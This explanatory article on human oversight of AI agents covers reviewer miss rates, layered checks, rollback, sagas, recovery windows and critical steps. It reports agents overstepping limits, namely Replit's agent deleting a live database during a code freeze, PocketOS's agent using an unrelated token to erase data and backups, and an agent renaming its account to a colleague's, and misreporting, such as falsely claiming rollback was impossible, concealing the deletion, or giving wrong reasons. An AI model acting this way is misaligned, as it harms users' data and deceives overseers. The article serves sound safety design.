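# Human oversight of AI agents: error tolerance, independent verification and reviewer error

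## How an agent's mistake becomes an accident

Human oversight of AI agents means having people check, correct or stop software that carries out tasks on its own. An *agent* is an AI system that pursues a goal through many steps and acts on software, data or other systems. For example, a program that reads a complaint, looks up the order, issues a refund and writes back to the customer is an agent, but a chatbot that only answers a question is not. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) makes a similar distinction. Its interviews with software developers covered tools that plan and act by themselves and left out those that only complete a line of code.

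Agents make ordinary mistakes, such as misreading a request, losing track of an earlier decision, or calling another program with the wrong input. The usual remedy is to have a person approve, check or audit what the agent proposes or has done. This person is the *reviewer*, and is very often also the user who wanted the task done. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) focuses on this double role.

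The reviewer's main evidence is the *trace*, the record of the agent's steps, its calls to other programs (tool calls) and its stated reasons. Traces are long and dense, and Mitchell and colleagues point out that they can grow faster than anyone can read them. The stated reasons are also not always the real ones. One developer told Dhanorkar and colleagues that about 10% of the time his agent gave the wrong reason for what it had done, and that it sounded just as confident when it did.

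In a hypothetical example, a mail-order company has a customer database in which many people appear twice because they ordered once by telephone and later online. In each run, an agent takes one pair of suspected duplicates and compares the names, addresses and past orders. If the records seem to belong to one person, it merges them and deletes the spare. Occasionally it merges the records of a mother and daughter who share a name and address.

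### Before, during and after

A person can catch the bad merge at three points. With approval, the agent proposes the merge and waits for a reviewer to accept it. With monitoring, the reviewer watches the trace during the run and interrupts if something looks wrong. With an audit, someone checks afterwards, perhaps the same evening, and perhaps only a sample of runs. Rejecting the merge at approval prevents any change to the database. If an auditor finds it a week later, the company has to repair the database, and it may be too late to do so.

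Of these three, developers mostly talked about review after the fact when Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025. The sample is narrow, since 12 of the developers were the researchers' own colleagues at Microsoft. They rarely watched an agent live. The researchers suspect this is because the tasks were small, and when an agent finishes quickly, a developer may as well wait and look at the result. Developers reviewed more closely when more was at stake. One read and approved every line bound for a larger system, while another was content to let the agent "run wild" on prototypes. Review was also repetitive, because an agent that fixed one fault might have changed something elsewhere, and the developer had to read everything again.

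The same developers did a lot of work before the agent took any steps. They set standing limits, such as a list of files the agent may never delete, and drafted plans with it. Most of this work prevents errors, but a developer who reads a draft plan can also remove a bad step before the agent carries it out.

Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) watched 19 developers at work for *The Work Behind Delegation* and reached a compatible conclusion. They began with Sheridan's five stages of supervising autopilots and industrial robots: plan, teach, monitor, intervene and learn. They needed seven stages for coding agents, and the new ones include waiting and reviewing. This seems to be a real difference from the cockpit, because a pilot stays with the process, whereas a developer may do something else and come back to a finished product.

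### How people oversee deployed agents

Figures on agents in daily use are scarce. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) draws on 20 interviews with teams and a survey that yielded data on 86 systems in full or trial operation, all gathered between April and November 2025. Its abstract reports that 68% of the systems execute at most ten steps before a person intervenes, and that 74% depend primarily on human evaluation.

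The 68% and 74% figures both need careful reading. The 68% comes from 60 answers to a question about how many steps the agent can take before it requires user input (47% chose "four or fewer"). That input may be a check on the agent's work, but it may equally be the user's next request. The 74% comes from only 31 respondents, who could tick every method that gave them confidence in their system's output. The human methods listed included red teaming, in which testers try to make the system fail instead of reviewing its everyday work. About three quarters of these teams therefore used some form of human evaluation, but the survey did not measure whether they relied on it more than on any other method.

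Of the 20 teams interviewed, 16 had their agents follow a workflow that people had laid out beforehand. In one case the agent suggests a repair to a live computer system and an engineer carries it out. Six teams let their agents read data but not change it. Others used a second AI model to score the agent's answers, sent the doubtful ones to an expert and had people check a random sample of the rest. Pan and colleagues warn that their sample leans towards their own professional networks and that the percentages are not fixed estimates of how common each practice is. Still, the agents they describe were tightly restricted, and a human usually made the final check.

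Coding agents have more freedom to act, and their users give them more over time. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed use of its coding agent, Claude Code. New users let the agent run without approving any individual step in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic plausibly interprets this as a shift from approving steps to monitoring the agent. But although an interruption shows that a user noticed something, the interruption rate doesn't measure how much users missed.

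The company also looked at nearly a million tool calls by agents that its customers had built. A human appeared to be involved in 73% of them, and 0.8% appeared irreversible. These figures are rough because Claude made the classifications and could not see what customers did downstream. A rate of 0.8% per call is still concerning, since it amounts to one irreversible action in every 125 calls if spread evenly.

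In August 2026 step-by-step human approval stopped being the normal arrangement even in Claude Code. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), an automated check now screens each action in new sessions for individual and team subscribers, and it hands approval back to the user if it keeps blocking the agent. Until then users had approved 97% of the requests for permission, although they rejected 39% of the plans that the agent put to them. (The 97% is not a miss rate. Most of the requests were probably harmless.)

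The volume of code that agents produce also makes full review harder. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) describes a project in which reading all the code was not a realistic form of oversight. It also repeats one developer's account that a week's output grew from a few hundred lines to between 10,000 and 20,000 once agents wrote the code. The 2025 survey is therefore best read as describing cautious early practice.

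### Error, missed error, lasting harm

An agent's error becomes an accident only if detection and recovery both fail. For example, an agent might merge a mother's record with her daughter's. Detection fails if the reviewer approves the merge. Recovery fails if nobody separates the records before the damage is done, or if nobody can because the deleted record was the only copy. The lasting harm is that one woman loses her payment history, or the other's credit suffers for debts that were never hers.

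*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as monitoring plus intervening, and a reviewer can fail at either. For example, a reviewer may notice that the merge looks odd but lack the authority or the technical means to stop it. The paper also proposes judging oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, which is a much stricter test than whether a person was in the loop.

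A real trace shows that one of these stages can happen without the next. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) retells a run in a simulated software company, where an agent had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner for the location of some code. The agent, logged into the company chat as an administrator, renamed its own account "Alex Turner". It then sent the question to somebody else and reported for 81 further turns that it was waiting for a reply. Evidence of the mistake was visible in the trace the whole time, but nothing in the run acted on it, and nobody restored the account name. Resetting the agent to an earlier state would not have restored the name either, because the change was stored in the chat system.

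Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed runs from six multi-agent systems. The original mistake occurred a median of 18% of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, the trace contained evidence against the mistake before the failure, but in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. A problem was flagged in 31% of all the runs, but no response removed it.

That last result should be treated with caution because the sample contains only failed runs, which leaves out most cases in which an agent noticed a mistake and repaired it. An AI model also annotated the runs, which were benchmark exercises without human reviewers. The distinction between evidence in the trace, a warning, and a repair still holds despite these limitations, since a run can have the first two without the third.

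The *catch rate* is the share of real errors that a check stops, and the *miss rate* is the share that it lets through, including errors that the reviewer notices but does not stop. A *false alarm* is the rejection of correct work. Catch rates mean little without information about false alarms, because a reviewer who rejected every merge would catch every error but also block all the agent's correct work.

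### Layers with holes in them

Few organisations rely on one reviewer. The mail-order company might have a rule that blocks merges when birth dates differ, then the reviewer, then a nightly backup, and finally customers who ring up to complain. The psychologist James Reason compared such a series of barriers to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes. *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* summarises his idea by saying that the holes open and close at random, and harm occurs when they all line up by chance. Reason's model shifted attention from the person who made the last mistake to the system around that person, and it became very popular among people who work on patient safety.

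*How Metaphors of Organizational Accidents and Their Graphical Representations Can Guide* describes two kinds of holes. Active failures are slips and violations by people on the front line, such as a reviewer clicking "approve" on the wrong pair. Latent failures originate away from the front line, in poor management decisions or flawed technical design.

The model's weak point is its assumption that the holes are random. If two checks each miss 10% of errors and their misses are unrelated, only 1% of errors get past both. If both always miss the same errors, 10% get past and the second check adds nothing. Latent failures can open holes in several slices at once. For example, if the company's software hides the birth date to keep the screen tidy, the agent cannot use it, and neither the reviewer nor a second reviewer can see it. *A review of accident models and incident analysis techniques*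 makes the general point that the assumptions inside an accident model shape the analysis and its results. Anyone who assumes random holes will be tempted to multiply the miss rates together and will get a number that is too small.

### One run in 500

It is possible to multiply safely, provided that each number takes account of what went wrong before it. For a single run of the merging agent:

P(lasting harm) = P(error) × P(missed, given error) × P(not recovered, given missed)

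Suppose the agent proposes a wrong merge in 2% of its runs, the reviewer, who must approve each merge, misses 40% of those, and the company fails to fix 25% of the ones the reviewer misses. The chance that a run causes lasting harm is then 0.02 × 0.40 × 0.25 = 0.002, or 1 in 500. An audit that finds a bad merge afterward affects the 25% figure, because by then the company has to recover from the merge and can no longer just reject it.

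Now the company buys a better agent, which errs in only 0.5% of runs. The reviewer, who hardly ever sees a mistake any more, begins to trust it, and the miss rate climbs to 80%. The risk is 0.005 × 0.80 × 0.25 = 0.001, or 1 run in 1,000. The agent errs a quarter as often, but the risk has only halved. All of these figures are invented, and it is easiest to see what they do in a batch of 10,000 runs:

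| In 10,000 runs | First agent, 40% missed | Better agent, still 40% missed | Better agent, 80% missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors | 200 | 50 | 50 |
| Missed by the reviewer | 80 | 20 | 40 |
| Lasting harm | 20 | 5 | 10 |

The change is still an improvement, and with these numbers the reviewer alone could not cancel it, since the risk would be 1 run in 800 even if every error got through. But unnoticed mistakes tend to persist for longer, and if this raised the share that the company cannot correct from 25% to 50%, the risk would return to 1 in 500. A better agent may also get more work, and with twice as many runs, the company would harm as many customers as before.

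False alarms also become a larger share of rejections. If the reviewer wrongly rejects 5% of correct merges, the first agent's work leads to 490 false alarms and 120 real catches. With the better agent and the less watchful reviewer, there are about 500 false alarms and 10 real catches, so roughly 49 in every 50 rejections are mistaken. A reviewer who is wrong this often has little encouragement to keep objecting.

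A miss rate of 40% may be too low. In an experiment reported by Anthropic, 1,053 paid testers worked through a coding session in which one permission request was for a plainly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 refused it, a catch rate of 13.6%. At a miss rate of 86.4%, the first agent's risk would be about 1 run in 230. The figure does not apply directly to a clerk who knows the customers, because the testers were not working on their own code and Anthropic was arguing for replacing human approval with its own product.

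The same caution applies to any miss rate taken from elsewhere, because the formula requires the rate at which this reviewer misses this agent's errors. As an agent improves, it may well stop making the obvious mistakes first, and those that remain could be harder to spot even for an alert reviewer.

The people who build the agent mostly determine its error rate. The company that uses it has more control over the miss rate and recovery. The miss rate depends on which steps a person has to approve, and on whether a second reviewer or another AI system would catch what the first reviewer missed. It also depends on how the rarity of errors affects reviewers' attention, and on how readily people accept a wrong answer because a machine gave it. Recovery depends on whether anyone can still separate the two records, how long they have and what it costs. Of the three, only recovery still helps after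 a reviewer has approved the agent's mistake, and the company can improve it without making anyone more attentive.

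## Error tolerance and recoverability

If a reviewer approves a wrong merge, the harm depends on how much the merge can change and whether someone can still reverse it. A system is *error-tolerant* if a single mistake, by a person or a machine, does not by itself cause serious harm. For example, a word processor tolerates an accidental deletion because the user can undo it.

Error prevention is meant to stop the mistake from happening, for instance by giving the merging agent clearer instructions. People who design for error tolerance assume that some mistakes will happen anyway.

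Error tolerance differs from fault tolerance, which is an engineering term for a system's ability to keep working when a part of it breaks, usually because a spare takes over. If an agent mistakenly merges a mother's customer record with her daughter's, a fault-tolerant database whose first disk has failed will still carry out the merge on the second. Fail-safe design makes a system enter a harmless state when something goes wrong. For example, a train's brakes engage when they lose air pressure. This suits trains, because a stationary train is usually safe, but an agent that stops halfway through a merge may leave one customer's orders spread over two records. Wang and colleagues add that stopping can keep a run safe and still leave the task undone.

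Safety engineers worked out most of these ideas for human operators. Jens Rasmussen, who studied how people run industrial plants, thought operators have to try things to learn, and he regarded many errors as experiments that went wrong in an unforgiving environment. In *Coping with Human Errors through System Design* (1989), he and Kim Vicente therefore argued that designers should make the effects of an error visible and let the operator reverse them. The merging agent needs both, because the company may be able to reverse a merge, but nobody will do it if the screen shows only "merge complete".

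In *The Design of Everyday Things* (1988), Donald Norman similarly recommended letting people undo their actions and making irreversible actions harder to perform. He had little faith in the usual alternative, a box that asks whether the user is sure, because someone about to delete the wrong file is sure they want to delete it and doesn't recheck the file's name.

Charles Perrow's *Normal Accidents* (1984) explains why there is often no time to reverse an error. In a tightly coupled system, each step sets off the next with little slack, so an error spreads before anyone understands it. In a loosely coupled system, people can pause or improvise. The mail-order company would couple its systems tightly if every merge immediately changed a customer's bills and credit limit. If it holds merges back until the next morning, a bad merge affects only the database until then. But Perrow thought that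 some accidents are unavoidable in systems that are both tightly coupled and complex, and that extra safety devices can add to the complexity.

### Keeping a mistake small

Engineers call everything that one mistake can affect its *blast radius*. Jarmak (2026) argues in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* that an agent's permissions determine this radius, and that a warning in its instructions doesn't shrink it, because the agent can still take the same actions. She recommends giving the agent read-only access by default. When it has to write, it should get permission for one named operation, on one limited target, for a short time.

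For the merging agent, this could mean a small program that accepts two customer numbers, merges the records and moves the spare one to an archive. The agent can change the database only by calling this program. It still needs broad read access. Jarmak cites one organisation's account of a year with internal agents, which reported that agents that saw too little made decisions on partial information, and that agents with broad write access turned small mistakes into large ones. Broad read access also carries a risk, because anything the agent can read may end up in its output.

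Permissions are also easy to get wrong. An agent that isn't allowed to delete a record might still find a password that lets it do so, or ask another program to delete it. Jarmak therefore recommends testing both what the permissions block and what they allow. The tester first tries the forbidden action with the agent's ordinary access and checks that the database blocks it. The tester then tries the permitted action with the temporary access and checks that it works, and that neighbouring destructive actions still fail. These tests need repeating whenever someone changes a role or a tool. The advice is sensible, but the evidence for it consists of incident reports and accounts from single organisations, and Jarmak says that it includes no controlled comparison.

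A test copy lets the agent make its mistakes on data that nobody uses. The company copies the customer database, runs the agent on the copy, and compares a few hundred merges with what a clerk would have done. But the copy goes out of date, so a merge that was right on Monday's copy may be wrong by Thursday. The copy also protects the real database only if the agent cannot reach that database from it.

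In a dry run, the agent works from the live data but only lists the changes it would make. Railway, which hosts databases and other software, offers something close to this. According to Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway collects a customer's changes, shows the differences, and applies nothing until the customer presses "deploy". A person would still have to spot the bad merge of mother and daughter in such a list, but a simple program can check the totals. If the company expects 300 merges and the list has 9,000, the program can stop the run without evaluating individual merges.

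Caps are useful against this kind of runaway. Suppose an update breaks the agent so that it merges the records of everyone who shares an address. If the database is limited to 100 merges a day, the company has at most 100 bad merges to repair after the first day. The cap has to count changed records, not requests, because a single request can empty a whole table.

Deletion should have its own delay. The company hides the spare record immediately, and a separate program erases it 30 days later. Abdelwahab has also shown how Railway delays the deletion of storage volumes, the virtual disks that hold its customers' data. The software calculates when the deletion is due, marks the volume, and does not erase it before then.

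A delay before permanent deletion must cover every way to delete the data, and Railway's 48-hour grace period did not. On 13 April 2026 a customer lost a volume and asked for it back. In the support thread *Postgress volume lost*, a Railway staff member explained that the grace period applied only to volumes deleted on the website's dashboard. Deletions through the API, the interface for other programs, were immediate and permanent. Agents usually use the API, so the grace period would not usually protect against their mistakes.

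### What recovery can bring back

*Recoverability* is the ability to return a system to an acceptable state after a mistake, in time and without too much expense or effort. Sometimes the company can restore an earlier state exactly, but sometimes it can only offset the effects with a new action, such as refunding a payment. Some effects cannot be undone, for example when someone has already read an email or learned a secret.

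A database groups changes into a *transaction*, and either all of them take effect or none do. If a merge moves the orders and then fails to move the address, the database *rolls back* to the exact state before the transaction began. This protects against a half-finished merge but not a completed one that was wrong, because a transaction can't be rolled back once it has committed (taken permanent effect).

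After that point the company needs an older copy. Replit, whose agent builds and runs software for its customers, keeps a continuous history of each live database, and a customer can restore the database to any second within a set window. Restoring replaces the live data, so it also erases everything people entered after that second. If the mail-order company restored Monday's database on Friday to fix one merge, it would lose four days of orders. It would do better to load Monday's copy separately and copy only the daughter's record into the live database, although that takes longer and someone has to know which record to look for.

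Recoverability requires judgement as well as storage, because someone has to choose which copy to restore. *Recoverability as a System Primitive for Long-Horizon AI Agents* (2026) points out that a snapshot can be technically consistent and still contain a document that failed its checks or a plan that is out of date. The newest copy from before the complaint may already contain a dozen other bad merges.

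For actions that a database cannot roll back, the standard method comes from Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem's *Sagas* (1987). They were concerned with transactions so long that they would keep everybody else waiting. Their solution, as *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) explains it, was to split the long transaction into small ones, each of which commits on its own and has a *compensating action* that can undo its effects. If the steps are T1 to Tn and the compensating actions are C1 to Cn, the system should end with one of two histories:

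T1, T2, …, Tn

or

T1, …, Tj, Cj, …, C1

A saga either completes every step or stops at step j and compensates backwards from there. The order matters because later steps often depend on earlier ones. *Janus* (2026), a saga system for AI agents, works out these dependencies from the agent's plan and compensates in the reverse order.

The wrong merge of mother and daughter might look like this as a saga:

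| Step | Compensating action | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Move the daughter's orders to her mother's record | Move them back, from a saved list of order numbers | Nothing, if nobody used the merged record meanwhile |
| Archive the daughter's record | Reactivate it | Nothing, if she did not try to order meanwhile |
| Refund what looks like a double payment | Charge her again | Two extra lines on a bank statement, and possibly a complaint |
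| Email the mother a combined order history | None, apart from an apology | The mother knows what her daughter bought |

However, the saga would not start its second history by itself, because every step succeeded. The compensating actions would run only after a person or a check found that the two customers are different people. Sagas also let others see intermediate results, so a second agent may have posted new orders to the merged record in the meantime, and moving the old ones back would then not be enough. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) raises this problem of interleaved actions by several agents. It also proposes a useful rule that whoever allows an agent to take an action with side effects should specify the compensating action at the same time. The company could not do this for the last row of the table, and it would find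 that out before the agent sent anything.

The same work notes that nobody can unsend an email. A correction may limit the harm, but it doesn't make the recipient forget. A company can make a leaked password worthless by changing it, but it can't change a customer's leaked purchase history. Delaying an action can sometimes make it reversible. An email that waits in the outbox for an hour is still only a database record that anyone can delete. If an action can't be delayed, the remaining options are to bar the agent from taking it or to have a person approve it first.

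In *Rewind, Repair, Replay* (2002), written for operators of large computer systems, Aaron Brown and David Patterson combined restoration with something like compensation. In the running example, the company first *rewinds* the database to the moment before the faulty run. It then *repairs* the cause, perhaps by adding birth dates to the matching rule. Finally, it *replays* everything legitimate that happened since, such as orders and payments, on the repaired system. Replay avoids the main drawback of a plain restore, which is the loss of good work, but it can produce a history that contradicts what outsiders have already seen. For example, a customer may hold an invoice that the company never issued in the repaired version of the week. Brown and Patterson accepted that such contradictions would remain and that the system would have to handle them openly, for example by explaining the change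 to the user.

### Undo systems for agents

Replay is harder when an agent did the original work. Ordinary software makes a retry safe by labelling each request, so that a bank, for example, can recognise a duplicate refund request and ignore it. An agent's model writes the request afresh each time. As Wang and colleagues explain, the second version may differ in wording or even in content, so the label may not match. An agent restored to an earlier state can therefore repeat a payment it has already made.

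In a demonstration, Jarmak stopped an agent's process after it had requested a change in an outside system but before it had recorded the change as complete. A simple recovery program found no record, sent the request again and reported success. A more careful program, which had recorded the intended request beforehand, did not resend it. It marked the result as unknown and stopped so that somebody could check. This was one trial on one machine, but improving the model would not close the gap between making the outside change and recording it.

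The undo systems of 2025 and 2026 mostly reverse changes on the agent's own computer. *AgentRewind* (2026) describes several, including one that returns a browser to an earlier page and another that restores the files and running programs in a sandbox, a closed-off environment where the agent works. AgentRewind itself restores both the environment and the agent's context (the text its model is working from). It also keeps notes on the abandoned attempt so that the agent doesn't repeat the same mistake.

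In *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026), a separate AI reviewer examines the run at set intervals and whenever the agent asks for a rollback. It recommends a rollback only if changing the saved state could remove the obstacle. This restriction is sensible. If the merging agent fails because the birth dates in the database are wrong, returning it to an earlier step will not correct them.

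*SagaLLM* (2025) uses compensation instead. It saves the inputs, outputs and reasoning of each operation and uses them to reverse the operation's effects if it fails. When a whole workflow fails, it compensates the operations one by one, following their dependencies. *Robust Agent Compensation* objects that SagaLLM relies on prompts to a language model for parts of this work, so the repair is open to the same kinds of fabrication and error as the original task. Its own system works from a log of the agent's actions. This seems the better design for a safety measure, because a repair mechanism should not fail for the same reasons as the thing it repairs.

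Little is known about how well any of this works. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of 435 works on agents with lasting memory, found some form of rollback in only 27 of them, about 6%, and no work that measured recovery. Database engineers have long measured how often recovery succeeds and how long it takes, but researchers who study agent memory have not adopted such measures. For Robust Agent Compensation, one potential benchmark was unsuitable because it contained only read-only queries, which left nothing to undo. *Janus* does report tests, in which the software replays old saga records after each update and checks that they still lead to the same result. These tests cover the consistency of the software but not the repair of an agent's mistake.

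Wang and colleagues provide the most informative figure. In 35 of their 95 failed runs (37%), restoring the agent's own state to just before the first mistake would have been enough to recover. In 56 runs the fault lay in the plan, the task description or the stopping rule, so a restored agent would probably have done the same thing again. In the remaining four, the error had spread to information that several agents shared. The AI annotator made these judgements, and nobody reran the agents to check them. No action touched a shared or outside system in 92 of the runs, so restoring the agent's state would presumably be enough less often in a sample that included refunds and emails.

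No general mechanism guarantees that an agent's effects on the outside world can be undone. *Agent libOS* (2026) reviewed systems for reliable execution and found that each guarantee about outside effects depends on something specific, such as a compensating action or a record of completed requests, and holds only within that scope. The mail-order company therefore has to go through its agent's actions and work out what would reverse each one.

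### The recovery window

A backup is useful only if somebody needs it before it expires. Recovery therefore has to meet a simple condition:

detection time + repair time ≤ recovery window

Suppose the mail-order company keeps backups for 7 days and finds bad merges only at a monthly reconciliation, when a clerk compares payments with customer records. If errors are spread evenly over the 30 days, about 23% (7/30) will have occurred in the last 7 days and can still be reversed from a backup. For the other 77%, the company will already have deleted the last backup made before the error.

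Repair time shortens the window further. If the clerk needs two days to find the right backup and secure the old record, the company can recover only from errors made in the last five days. With a window of W days, a repair time of R days and a check every I days, the share of errors the company can recover from is (W − R)/I, limited to the range 0% to 100%.

| Recovery window | Time between checks | Recoverable, instant repair | Recoverable, two-day repair |
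|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 30 days | 23% | 17% |
| 28 days | 30 days | 93% | 87% |
| 7 days | 7 days | 100% | 71% |
| 48 hours | 7 days | 29% | 0% |

The table assumes that each check finds every error. If the reconciliation finds only half of the bad merges, all the percentages halve, because by the next check it is too late to reverse the rest. For the first agent in the earlier example, if the company couldn't reverse 77% of bad merges, the risk of lasting harm would rise from 1 run in 500 to about 1 in 160, assuming that every merge it can't reverse does lasting harm.

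These windows are realistic. Replit keeps 7 days of history for a live database by default. Customers can cut this to 6 hours or switch it off, and on some plans they can extend it to 28 days. A longer history uses more storage, which customers pay for. The table suggests that a company that doesn't want to pay for this can do about as well by reconciling weekly instead of monthly.

An error has to be reversed before the earliest deadline, which may come before the backups expire. If the company sends its bills on the first of the month, there are only two or three days to undo a merge from the 29th before the mother receives her daughter's bill. Short windows can also expire over a weekend. A 48-hour delay that starts at 4 p.m. on a Friday ends at 4 p.m. on Sunday, before anyone is back at work.

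### Whether safeguards invite carelessness

People who know they can undo a mistake may take less care to avoid it. Psychologists call this risk compensation, and most of the evidence concerns cars. Sam Peltzman argued in *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975) that American drivers had offset the benefit of compulsory safety equipment by driving more dangerously. In a trial with Munich taxis, cars with anti-lock brakes had about as many accidents as cars without them. However, Alma Cohen and Liran Einav (2003) studied American seat-belt laws and found no significant evidence that the laws made drivers more careless. One plausible explanation is that drivers feel better brakes every day, whereas a seat belt does nothing noticeable until a crash. An undo button is more like the brakes in this respect, because people notice its benefit in ordinary use.

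There is little direct evidence about agents. The developer who let his agent "run wild" on prototypes did what the objection predicts, but this was reasonable because little could go wrong. The arithmetic is also fairly reassuring. Extending the backups from 7 to 28 days cuts the share of errors that the monthly reconciliation finds too late from 77% to 7%, a factor of more than eleven. If a reviewer who now misses 40% of errors stopped checking altogether, the risk would rise by a factor of 2.5. The company would also have to give the agent several times as much work to lose the whole benefit.

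This holds only if the safeguard exists. A company that is less careful because it wrongly believes it has backups takes on extra risk with no protection. This was part of what happened in two well-documented deletions.

### Two deleted databases

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who founded SaaStr, a community for software companies, spent nine days building an application with Replit's agent. The agent then deleted the live database, which, according to SaaStr, held 1,206 records of executives and more than 1,196 company profiles. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a ban on any changes, and had repeated the instruction eleven times in capital letters. But the freeze was only a written instruction. SaaStr found no way to enforce it in Replit's system, and the agent still had write access to the data.

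In its account, SaaStr also admits a mistake of its own. The team had not realised that the test and live versions used the same database.

When Lemkin asked about recovery, the agent told him that a rollback would not work and that it had destroyed all versions of the database. This was false, and Lemkin recovered the data, as Fortune (2025) reported. The Stack quotes Replit's introductory documentation as stating that a rollback also reverses changes to the database. SaaStr attributes the error to the agent's lack of access to the internal documentation on backups. A user who believes such a claim may let the recovery window run out while the data still exists. Lemkin told Fortune that he would have challenged the claim had he known then what he knew now.

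(Later versions of the story have grown. Huang (2026), in *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why*, writes that the agent invented four thousand user records to cover the damage. Neither SaaStr's account nor Fortune's report contains this, although SaaStr does say that the agent tried to conceal the deletion.)

Within days Replit announced that it would separate test databases from live ones automatically, make rollback easier and add a mode in which the agent can only plan. The separation is the most valuable of these changes because it doesn't depend on the agent following an instruction. It also means that, according to Replit's current documentation, rolling back to a checkpoint restores the code and the test database but never the live one, which needs a separate restore.

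The second case happened on 24 April 2026 at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car-rental firms. Its founder, Jer Crane, describes it in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. A coding agent, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in the coding tool Cursor, was working in the test environment when some login details didn't match. It decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway. It searched for an access token (a kind of password for programs) and found one in an unrelated file. Somebody had created the token to manage web addresses, but it also allowed deletion. In nine seconds, one API call erased the live database and the backups that Railway kept on the same volume.

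When asked to explain, the agent said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only the test environment. Whatever its real reason, the agent would have done no harm if its token had not given it access to live data. Crane and Railway disagree about why the token gave that access. Crane writes that Railway's tokens have no limits at all. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed, but concedes that the website did not make the choice obvious and that the easiest path led to a token with too much access.

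Another customer had lost a volume by the same route through the API eleven days earlier. Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to that route and now also delays the deletion of backups.

Crane's most recent usable backup was three months old, and more than 30 hours after the deletion Railway still could not tell him whether it had anything newer. Railway turned out to have a newer copy, and Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reported on 30 April that both sides said the data had been recovered. Abdelwahab writes that the deletion had only made the backups look unavailable, and that Railway also keeps separate copies offsite in case a data centre fails. He doesn't state which copy the recovery used. Jarmak, who retells what is evidently the same incident, still describes the backups as unrecoverable, as they appeared to be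 when Crane wrote his post.

Her conclusion still holds. No credential an agent can obtain should allow it to delete backups, overwrite them or shorten how long the company keeps them. The agent can still see when the last backup ran through a read-only display.

The deletion disrupted PocketOS's business before the data was restored. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect their rental cars, and the rental firms that used PocketOS had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild those bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

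## Choosing which steps a person must approve

The PocketOS agent erased a live database with one call that nobody had to approve. But if a person had to approve every call, the company would gain little from having an agent, so it has to choose the steps at which the agent must wait for a person's approval.

People who work in industrial safety call the steps that most need this care *critical steps*. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Human Performance Improvement Handbook* (2009), which is part of the same tradition, adapts methods from commercial nuclear power for people who work at the department's sites. Its strategy is to reduce human error and to manage the controls that limit the harm when errors happen anyway. The department's Idaho National Laboratory defines a critical step as one within the worker's control that is typically irreversible and could have an unwanted outcome if performed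 incorrectly. *The Hidden Power of Critical Steps*, from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, likewise describes a step that is unrecoverable if done wrong. Routledge's description of a book on the subject is stricter and requires the harm to be immediate, irreversible and intolerable, although the mistake that causes it may be in an earlier action.

For agents, it is more useful to call a step critical if doing it wrongly causes serious harm immediately, or serious harm that nobody can undo. If only irreversible harm counted, the deletion of PocketOS's data would not qualify, because the company got the data back, even though the deletion had already disrupted the rental firms' business.

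A step can be important, difficult or uncertain without being critical. The rule that selects possible duplicates is important because it affects every later merge, but selecting a pair harms nobody. Comparing twenty years of orders is difficult, but the agent only reads them. The agent may be unsure whether two customers are the same person, but a wrong guess does little harm if the agent only adds a note for a clerk. Permanently deleting a record, however, is critical even though it is easy, and an agent can be completely confident while deleting the wrong one.

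### A backup, an email and a configuration file

Suppose the merging agent deletes a backup to free space. This does no immediate harm, because the live database still works. If the company has two other recent copies, the deletion is hardly critical. But if the deleted backup was the only copy, the company can no longer reverse a bad merge, so many previously harmless steps become critical. A reviewer who sees only "delete backup 14" cannot tell whether other copies exist.

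The company has to classify sending an email by what the email contains and who receives it, because being irreversible doesn't by itself make the step critical. A delivery notice sent to the wrong customer is a nuisance, but sending a woman's purchase history to her mother could violate her privacy. Requiring approval for every email would be safe, but reviewers would spend most of their time on delivery notices.

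The configuration file is different because the harm comes later. Suppose the agent edits the matching rule to ignore birth dates, and the new rule takes effect next Monday. Anyone can change it back until then, so the critical step is the activation, which may happen automatically at midnight. Someone has to check the file before then, and the company has a week to arrange this. If it doesn't, the edit is the last point where a person is sure to be involved, so the edit should require approval.

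### When a check pays

Reviewers' time is limited, so the company also needs a way to compare steps. Let *p* be the chance that a step is wrong, *d* the catch rate, *L* the loss avoided by catching the error, and *c* the cost of the check. Without a check, the expected loss is pL. With one, the company pays c and still expects to lose p(1 − d)L from the errors that the reviewer misses. The difference is:

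pL − [c + p(1 − d)L] = pdL − c

A check is worthwhile when p × d × L > c, where p is the error rate, d is the probability that the check catches an error, L is the loss avoided by catching it, and c is the cost of the check. The break-even error rate is therefore c/(dL). L is the damage the error would do minus the cost of correcting it in time, and c should include false alarms as well as the reviewer's time.

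Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, uses an example in which it takes 27 minutes to check every figure in a short financial brief, and a wrong figure that reaches the client costs 600 minutes. A complete check finds every error, so d is 1 and the break-even error rate is 27/600, or 4.5%. If the reviewer catches only 40% of errors, the break-even rate rises to 27/(0.4 × 600), or 11.25%. (Lijo set both costs for an experiment and did not measure them.)

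| Error rate | Expected loss without a check | Net gain if the reviewer catches 100% | Net gain if the reviewer catches 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 12 minutes | −15 minutes | −22 minutes |
| 5% | 30 minutes | +3 minutes | −15 minutes |
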